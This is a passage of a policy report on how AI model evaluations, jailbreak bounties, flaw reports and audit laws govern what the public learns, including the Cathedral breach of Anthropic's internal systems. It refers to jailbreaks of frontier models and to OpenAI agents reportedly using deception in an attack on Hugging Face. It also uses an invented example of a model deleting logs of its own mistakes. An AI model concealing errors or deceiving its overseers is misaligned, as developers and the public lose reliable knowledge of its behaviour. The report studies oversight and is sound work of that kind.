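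Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute concluded that Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and that Britain can't count on AISI's access for more than two years. A British law might not secure that access if the American government wanted to keep a model in the United States.

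### What travels in private

A government tester that publishes nothing can still share its findings with the people best placed to act on them. The developer can repair a safeguard, and security agencies can prepare for the attacks a model makes possible.

| Who learns | From AISI | From CAISI since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own government | Results, including unpublished ones | Results, shared among agencies |
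| The developer | Findings before release, if it grants access in time | Presumably the same |
| The public | Many results, in AISI's own reports | The joint Kimi K3 assessment, and whatever developers choose to summarise |

Developers' summaries can give very little detail. Quartz reports that when Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it said the US government, AISI and other outsiders had attacked the models for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on all kinds of requests. Within days the American government barred foreigners from using both models, and Anthropic took them off the global market for several weeks. According to Minval Politika, the government acted because the authorities had found a jailbreak.

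These two accounts don't necessarily conflict. The jailbreak may have worked only for some requests, or someone may have found it after the earlier tests ended. A short public report could have clarified this without explaining how the jailbreak worked. CAISI was an obvious body to write one, but officials had just told it to stop publishing its assessments.

### Does secrecy make anyone safer?

Officials haven't detailed the security argument against publishing, but there are plausible reasons for secrecy. Criminals and foreign spies can use a public ranking of models by hacking skill to decide which ones are most worth stealing or misusing. A detailed report can also reveal what a government knows how to test, and therefore what it might miss. Security agencies that contribute secret methods or intelligence to an evaluation will want to control the results. Developers may also share more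 with a tester that never publishes.

Most of this is a stronger reason to withhold details than to withhold results, because defenders need the results too. A hospital or water company can't prepare for an ability it doesn't know exists. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so it has good reason to take secrecy seriously. Zero Energy was also an invented network, so its results were safer to discuss than those of a test on a real company's systems.

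The argument doesn't apply to some of what CAISI has reportedly withheld. Knowing that a Chinese chatbot repeats party slogans doesn't help anyone attack a computer or make a weapon, and it could help people decide whether to trust the chatbot. In a June post that Marcus (2026) shared, Janet Egan welcomed the involvement of security officials but argued that hiding CAISI's evaluations "just means fewer eyes on the science".

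Secrecy can also protect a government from embarrassment. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST exercise found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with it told Wired that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. A publicly funded tester doesn't have to depend on companies, but it answers to politicians who may have their own reasons to hide a result.

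CAISI also published little. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, and AISI still reports on many of the same American models. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tested, asked for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. The company had an interest in dealing with a familiar civilian body, because security agencies might have delayed its releases.

AISI's reports can replace CAISI's only for the models AISI gets to test. AISI was free to publish but had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The American organisations that did have access presumably included CAISI, which could not publish.

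## Testers without an agreement: public benchmarks, flaw reports and the Cathedral dispute

When Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the institute could still test Fable 5.1, which anyone could test. Academics, benchmarking groups, auditors and unaffiliated red-teams can test released models and publish their findings without the developer's approval. OpenAI's contracts also let some hired testers publish without approval. Outside testers have more freedom than most evaluators but less access, and the developer's terms of service may forbid red-teaming.

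### What a released model can show

An outsider can give a released model any task and record what it does. That is enough to measure how many problems it solves, how often it refuses a request, or how often it deletes the log of a mistake. Outsiders can also run the same test on several developers' models and publish a ranking, which METR avoided in its four-developer report.

Testers without an agreement can't see models that a developer uses only internally, or faults it fixed before release. They usually can't see the full record of a model's reasoning either. Safeguards make some results ambiguous, because a model may refuse a dangerous question whether or not it could answer it. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that seeing only inputs and outputs is not enough for many rigorous audits. They also point out that developers decide who gets access and in what form,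 so an outsider can't count on repeating a test on the next model.

Open-weight models are an exception. Researchers can download one, run it on their own computers and examine its internal workings, and the developer can't alter or withdraw their copy. But the most capable models are closed.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, which created and runs the benchmark, published its own result for o3 of about 10%. TechRepublic reported two differences that may explain the gap. OpenAI's figure came from a prerelease version of the model, and the number of problems in FrontierMath had changed since December.

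Changing a benchmark's problems can change a model's score substantially even if the model stays the same. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 25 of 100 problems scores 25%. If the benchmark's makers add 50 problems that it can't solve, its score falls to 17%. They would have to add 150 such problems to lower it to 10%, so the change in problems would need to be drastic to explain the whole gap by itself. The difference between the two versions of o3 may well have mattered more.

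Epoch showed customers that the model they could buy did much worse on this test than OpenAI's announcement had led them to expect. But it couldn't establish whether the December figure was wrong, because outsiders had no access to the version OpenAI had tested. A tester with early access could have checked the claim when OpenAI made it, but under OpenAI's usual terms would have needed permission to publish the result.

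OpenAI also commissioned FrontierMath and owns its content. A developer that owns a test could prepare its models for the questions, and they would then score lower on new ones. The April result doesn't show that this happened, since two ordinary explanations could also account for it. But OpenAI's ownership gave readers a reason to want a score measured by someone else. Epoch had some connection to OpenAI, but it still published a result that was unfavorable to the company.

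### How benchmarkers publish today

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, still test released models themselves and publish the scores on their websites. Both also combine many benchmarks into a single index. Their main advantage is that they can test every model the same way, which developers often don't do.

Developers have reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, using different numbers of tasks and attempts. For several models, OpenAI reported scores on only 477 of the tasks. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 and all 500 for later models, and it averaged over anywhere from 5 to 25 attempts. If a model solves 80% of 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set is about 76%. A four-point gap could change which of two rival models looks better.

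An outside benchmarker can remove such differences, but its single set-up may suit some models better than others. Its results also tend to get less attention than the developers' own, which are available on release day. To publish scores that day, the benchmarker would need early access and would have to negotiate terms for it, as other early testers do.

### Rules against testing

Few developers object to benchmarkers asking their models difficult questions. Red-teaming, however, often breaches the terms of service, because red-teams try to make a model do what its developer has forbidden. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief by Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, concluded that the leading companies' terms legally prohibited outside research into safety and trustworthiness. For example, the companies didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT,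 Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security.

Klyman and colleagues reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Researchers need an account to study a closed model, so a suspension can end a project immediately. In July 2023, many of the companies had promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave researchers concrete protection.

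More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour for good-faith testers of AI models. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some such protection from company policies, established disclosure customs and the US Justice Department. Stanford HAI argues that extending this protection to AI testing would bring more testers, with more varied skills and more independence from developers.

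It is hard to tell who is acting in good faith, because a criminal looking for a jailbreak sends much the same requests as a researcher and could claim to be one when caught. Developers therefore want to decide for themselves. Anthropic's bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, has rules that give the company "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. This is understandable because the company has to stop real attacks, but it means that a researcher whose findings embarrass the company depends on its goodwill. An independent body that vetted researchers in advance would judge more fairly, although it might favour people with university posts over talented amateurs.

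### What bounties pay for and what they keep quiet

Anthropic's bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and other problems with what a model writes, which Anthropic asks people to report by email with enough detail to reproduce them. A separate, invitation-only programme rewards universal jailbreaks, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

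Some bounties require entrants to keep what they find secret. When OpenAI offered rewards in 2025 for jailbreaks that would make GPT-5 answer dangerous biology questions, entrants had to accept an NDA that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Keeping the prompts secret is sensible, but safety doesn't require keeping all the findings secret. If 100 people tried for a month and four succeeded, publishing those figures would give an attacker no method, and it would tell the public more than a statement that outside experts had tested the model.

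*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Nine of them allow public disclosure, including the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only three let people report anonymously, which matters to a researcher who has broken the terms of service to find the flaw.

### How a flaw report travels

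Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure for flaws that an attacker could use. The finder first tells whoever can repair the flaw, and tells the public later. For example, a researcher who discovers that certain requests make a released model delete its logs would tell the model's developer before publishing the finding.

1. The researcher repeats the test to make sure the fault is real, and records which model and version it affects.
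2. The researcher sends a private report to the developer and says whether and when they intend to publish.
3. The developer reproduces the fault and decides how urgent it is.
4. The developer works on a repair while the researcher keeps quiet for an agreed time.
5. After the repair, or when the time runs out, the researcher publishes. They may still leave out the exact requests if these would work on other models.

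The deadline gives the researcher some power, because a developer that ignores the report can't keep it secret forever.

Many reports fail at the second step. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know which reporting channels existed or which one applied to the flaw they had found, and developers may have two or three separate addresses. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Partly as a result, many people post jailbreaks on social media instead, sometimes irresponsibly.

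Repair can also take far longer than discovery. Anthropic follows the same procedure when it uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's open-source software. It notifies the maintainers privately, gives them time to fix the flaw and then publishes the details (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that 629 of those flaws, about one in eight, had been fixed (Anthropic, 2026).

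One critic, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted even fewer repairs. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor.

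These are flaws in ordinary software, but the same imbalance could affect reports about AI models. A developer's staff must read every report, including the mistaken ones, and a fixed deadline may pass before they reach the serious ones. Faults in models can also be harder to repair than faults in ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct a line of code and confirm that the flaw is gone. A developer that trains a model to refuse one dangerous request can't be sure it will refuse the same request worded differently, so the tester and the developer may disagree about whether the model is fixed.

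### One flaw, several developers

Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, and the finder has to report the flaw to each company on a different form. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's models could plausibly have the same weakness. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one company may therefore leave the other companies' users exposed.

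In June 2026 Longpre and colleagues proposed FLARE-AI, a free, open-source system that lets a person write one report and send it to everyone concerned. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that helped develop it.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the person reporting it to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise it shows only the questions that apply. Six questions are required, and the longest version has about 30.

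FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. The researcher can download it without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. FLARE-AI suggests some recipients based on the models named in the report. It doesn't store the report centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

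A researcher who reports a flaw to several developers at once must still decide when to publish. Suppose a jailbreak affects three companies, which need 10, 30 and 90 days to fix it. Publishing after the first fix would put customers of the other two companies at risk. Waiting for the last fix would leave customers of the first two uninformed for months after publication had stopped being a danger to them. Coordinators such as CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, negotiate publication dates for flaws in ordinary software. They could do the same for AI, but few AI researchers know about them.

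In November 2026, the security company Alt Security disclosed only some details of the dozens of flaws it had found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. The company had publicly identified five flaws, all of which had fixes by then. It had reported dozens more privately, and many still awaited repair, according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. By revealing roughly how many flaws remained, but not what they were, Alt Security warned businesses without giving attackers instructions.

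FLARE-AI addresses a real problem, but there is not yet any evidence that it increases the number of useful reports. By making reports easier to send, it may also give developers more bad ones to read, as Anthropic's project did with Stenberg, and it can't make a recipient act. Its most useful feature for the public may be that a researcher can send a copy to an incident database, so a record exists outside the developer even if the developer never replies.

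### Cathedral inside Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal business systems. It had entered Anthropic's bounty programme and was testing the company's defences rather than its models. Those defences also matter for AI safety, because they help stop people from stealing the models and using them without safeguards.

The two companies agree on the main facts. Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in, through weaknesses in business software that Anthropic and many other companies buy from suppliers. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. The systems also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post article, reports that the agents did not reach Anthropic's source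 code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude.

Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic and informed the makers of the software, whose names remain secret for security reasons. Anthropic switched off the affected services until the makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. The public learned about the intrusion from the Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

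| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 October | Cathedral enters Anthropic's systems |
| 10 October | Anthropic notices and cuts off access |
| 26 October | The Washington Post publishes its article |
| 31 October | Anthropic reports the leak to South Korea's privacy regulator |
| 7 November | Anthropic notifies business customers |
| 10 November | The regulator opens a formal investigation |

#### How serious it was

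Cathedral's report called the break-in a wake-up call for every company in America, because weaknesses in ordinary office software had been enough to compromise one of the most advanced of them. A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, worried that if a new company could do this, Chinese hackers probably could too.

Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and had exaggerated the consequences for national security. It also said the researchers had tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that nobody else appeared to have exploited the weaknesses.

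Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cybersecurity and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming report was good advertising. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The most useful opinion therefore comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who examined the findings for the Post. He considered the problem serious and said that connections to outside software are a problem across the industry, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

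That verdict seems fair. The intruders didn't get the models, which would have been far worse. But within hours, a startup's agents had reached some staff messages about a company's advanced models, and such messages may well contain the kind of secret that developers cite when they redact evaluators' reports.

#### Whether Cathedral broke the rules

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said in its report that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

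Both statements could be true, because a researcher might open very few files and still leave some of them out of the report. Only the records of what the agents did could settle the dispute, and neither company has published them. Under the programme's rules, Anthropic itself decides who has acted in good faith, so its accusation is not an independent ruling.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that outside suppliers own or operate. If the same limit applied to the bounty, Cathedral's route was outside what Anthropic had invited people to test. In the press accounts, though, Anthropic complained about undisclosed activity rather than the route. A safe harbour wouldn't have resolved the scope problem, because a developer can promise not to sue on its own behalf but can't permit an attack on someone else's software.

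Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* requires proper authorisation when Anthropic itself looks for flaws in closed-source software. It is not public whether Cathedral had authorisation from the suppliers.

#### The customers

Some of the exposed information belonged to people who had no part in the test. In South Korea it included names, email addresses, account numbers and spending figures from about 100 business accounts, as 서 and 최 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출*. Cathedral gave Anthropic written confirmation that it had deleted the data and would not use it. That reduces the harm, but customers have to trust a party they don't know.

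South Korean law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of this kind to the authorities and notify the people affected. Anthropic took 21 days to report it and 28 to tell its customers, according to a second article by the same reporters, *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고* (2026). Each delay could bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). Anthropic didn't answer the reporters' questions about the delays.

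Anthropic notified customers 12 days after the Post's article made the leak public, so some of them could have read about the break-in before the company contacted them. The article may have led Anthropic to send the notices sooner, or the company may already have been preparing them.

### Publishing without permission

When testers publish without permission, how much the public gains depends on what they tested. Benchmark scores put almost nobody in danger. If a benchmarker makes a mistake, the developer can point it out the same day and others can repeat the test. Epoch needed no approval to publish its o3 result, and requiring OpenAI's consent would only have added a way to delay or block it. Covert tests of safeguards, such as the US Government Accountability Office's, have a further public benefit because a developer can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about.

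Jailbreaks and security flaws are more dangerous to publish, but most of the danger is in the method, which researchers can usually leave out. Even naming a product can be risky, which is why the makers of the software that Cathedral's agents exploited remain anonymous. As a result, other companies that use the same software can't tell whether to check their own systems. The risk that someone will publish too much also grows as more testers learn of a flaw.

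Entering a live system to test it can itself cause harm. Cathedral exposed customers' information before anyone had decided what to publish, and withholding the method afterwards couldn't undo that. The case for requiring permission is therefore much stronger for live systems than for benchmarks, provided the permission covers the test and does not let the company suppress the result.

Freedom to publish also doesn't make up for a lack of access. No outsider with an ordinary account could have discovered that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages inside the company, or measured the pace of research at Anthropic. Those findings required cooperation from the developers, who set conditions in return. Unaffiliated testers are most useful for checking claims that can be tested from outside. If an official summary describes a released model's safeguards as strong but ordinary users keep getting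 past them, the developer can't hide that by redacting a report.

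## What laws and voluntary accords require to be published

Most of the findings described so far became public because the developer allowed it or because the tester needed nothing from the developer. A law could make disclosure compulsory, but it would have to give developers two separate duties: to let outsiders examine their models or practices, and to publish what those outsiders find.

A developer can have a duty to be tested without a duty to publish, or the reverse. In the invented case of the model that deleted logs of its mistakes in 12 of 200 runs, a developer that only had to allow testing could keep the evaluator's report to itself. One that only had to publish would have to describe its own tests, but might not know about the deletions if it never invited an evaluator.

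### California and New York: publish, but no need to be tested

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow much the same template. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither law requires an independent audit.

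A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Even that disclosure is an improvement on 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside tests for three of the eight developers it surveyed. But a developer that did use outside evaluators doesn't have to publish their conclusions separately or say whether the evaluators agree with its summary.

Under both laws, large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company uses third parties to assess risks, so a voluntary promise of outside testing can become enforceable. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, however, promise in their policies to invite evaluators "as appropriate", which is an easy commitment to meet.

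In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until 2028 to work out the criteria. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire an IVO, but those that do may pay it market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

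An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on its methods, its funding and governance, and changes to its application. The report does not have to include what the IVO finds at developers, such as deleted logs.

SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That may lead to more audits, but a developer that wants legal protection has little reason to publish one that went badly.

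### The European Union: tested, with the regulator as the main reader

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring companies to have their models tested. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), covers only models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

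Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test these models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exemptions. A company may skip the outside tests if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on how the two perform on benchmarks, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. There are only a few dozen testing organisations in the world, so a developer could plausibly claim that it couldn't find one, particularly if it starts looking late.

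Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the company picks the evaluator. It then sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which must include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why the company used none. The Code lets evaluators decide whether to publish their own findings, but it does not override existing confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator whose contract forbids publication still cannot publish.

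Signatories must publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The company first judges whether publication is necessary. The EU has thus made testing a fairly firm duty but publication a conditional one. This arrangement is still valuable because the AI Office, unlike a reader of a system card, can question a developer about a bad result.

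### Illinois: an annual audit, published with redactions

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The rest of the law closely follows the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

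Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each developer must hire an auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs. The developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls, and discloses its own methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

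However, the auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to test any models. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to check whether its models conceal mistakes. It runs the check, finds 12 deletions in 200 runs, and handles them as it promised. The auditor can truthfully report full compliance without mentioning the deletions. The public might learn of them from the developer's own risk summary, but only if the developer considers them relevant to catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

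The developer also decides what to redact, and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as discretionary. The state receives the redacted copy too, and the same redactions apply if the attorney general asks to see the report. It is therefore possible that nobody outside the developer and the auditor will ever read the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a court could presumably order it to hand that copy over.

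The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. This is better than the arrangement for OpenAI's monitoring review, in which evaluators couldn't independently disclose that anything was missing. But the developer writes the description, and the audit provisions don't give the auditor a right to publish its own version or to dispute a redaction, as METR can under its contract with Anthropic.

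Two of the law's terms may be hard to apply. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but evaluators such as Ajeya Cotra have argued that no settled methods exist for some of the most important questions. Neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other, a phrase the law doesn't define. It clearly rules out owning shares, but it's much less clear whether it would rule out a business partner, as Accenture is to Anthropic.

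Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send it a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Both kinds of report are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The state may pass individual incident reports to the legislature, but the annual report it must produce from 2029 will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents.

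The definition of an incident is also narrow, because most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had used deception to subvert the company's controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether they did.

### The White House accord: reviewed, with nothing to publish

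The signatories of the White House accord of 29 September 2026 promised an outside review but did not promise to publish its results, which is almost the reverse of SB 53. President Trump signed the accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them. The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports, including the auditor's, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

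NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. The text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later.

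The first deadlines were set on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

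The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check, and the committees may hold their first meetings without an audit to discuss. The roadmap is the only item on the list that the companies have promised to announce, and it will describe their plans rather than anyone's findings. A company could keep all of these promises even if its auditor published nothing.

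The government's separate plan for vetting models before release is even less open. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House intended to share the framework only with companies that might take part. Without seeing it, the public can't tell what passing the government's tests means.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could replace these promises with law. Three major proposals were under consideration by 4 December 2026, but none had been enacted, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could probably keep its audits.

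The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an independent verification organization licensed through the Commerce Department, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reported that the new version contains no binding federal safety standards.

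The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Because these evaluators wouldn't need a developer's invitation, they wouldn't face the pressure that METR and the Hugging Face investigators admitted to. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have released several more generations of models.

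Requiring a company to host evaluators would subject it to testing but would not require anyone to publish the findings. The new regulator would belong to the same department as CAISI, which kept testing models in 2026 after officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments. If Congress wants the public to see the findings, requiring their publication would be safer than leaving the decision to officials.

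Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Even without a published report, the public would know from a release that the government had approved the model, but not how close the decision was or what had worried the evaluators.

### The rules compared

A dash in the table marks a point that the accounts of the bill cited above don't settle.

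| Rule and status | Must outsiders test? | Who chooses them? | Who receives the findings? | What must the public be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Yes, with two exemptions | The developer | The developer and the AI Office | A summary of the developer's report, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | The developer, if it uses any | The developer | A summary of its risk assessments and results, and how far outsiders were involved |
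| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | No | Whoever hires the IVO | The client; the state learns only about methods | Nothing about findings |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | The developer | The developer in full; the state with redactions | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes, an audit of internal controls | Not specified, but the companies do the hiring | A committee of the company's board | Nothing about findings |
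| FRONTIER Act (July version, since revised) | Yes, every six months | – | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, by government evaluators | The government | Presumably the government | – |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | The government must approve a model before release | – | Presumably the government | – |

Under every rule adopted so far, the developer chooses, or at least hires, its outside testers. None of these rules guarantees that the public will see an evaluator's full report, and only Illinois requires the developer to publish any version of it.

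### Who should appoint and pay the auditor

Two papers from 2026 propose stronger systems. The first, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security. Auditors would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and the best work in the industry. They would examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally.

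Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit one of four assurance levels, which show how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best practice of early 2026. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

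They also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and they want those conclusions to lapse when the conditions change. METR's Frontier Risk Report would have benefited from such a rule, because its findings soon became outdated.

Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about payment. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They say others should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

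The paper's plan for publication resembles the Illinois law. The public would get a summary or a redacted report in a standard format covering the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of this auditing. These co-authors know the practical obstacles better than most people, but they also have an interest in demand for audits.

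Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November, focus on who pays for audits. They compare today's arrangements to the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. AI developers could do the same with auditors. If three out of ten competent auditors would pass a borderline developer, the developer has a 30% chance of passing when someone else assigns the auditor at random. If the developer can choose and knows the auditors' reputations, it will almost certainly hire one of the three.

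They propose a compulsory fund that companies would pay fees into on a sliding scale. An administrator independent of both companies and IVOs would select and pay the evaluator. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and what evidence they needed. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a different one. The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

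Kalkar and colleagues also propose an arbitration authority that would make binding decisions in disputes over access to evidence. If a company still failed to provide some of it, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding evidence.

Under this scheme, the public would get only a formal statement of what each evaluation examined, its overall result and its limitations. In the invented case, readers might learn that the model had failed a test of honest record-keeping, but not that it did so in 12 of 200 runs. The full findings would go to the company and the body that oversees IVOs, and to a regulator or court if the company had to take corrective action. Standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymous, combined results.

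That is much less than METR and Redwood Research published about the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI could have redacted nearly all of their report. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, every evaluation would produce a public statement, and a company couldn't suppress an unfavourable finding. Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring the statement and letting the evaluator publish as much of the evidence as an arbitrator allows.

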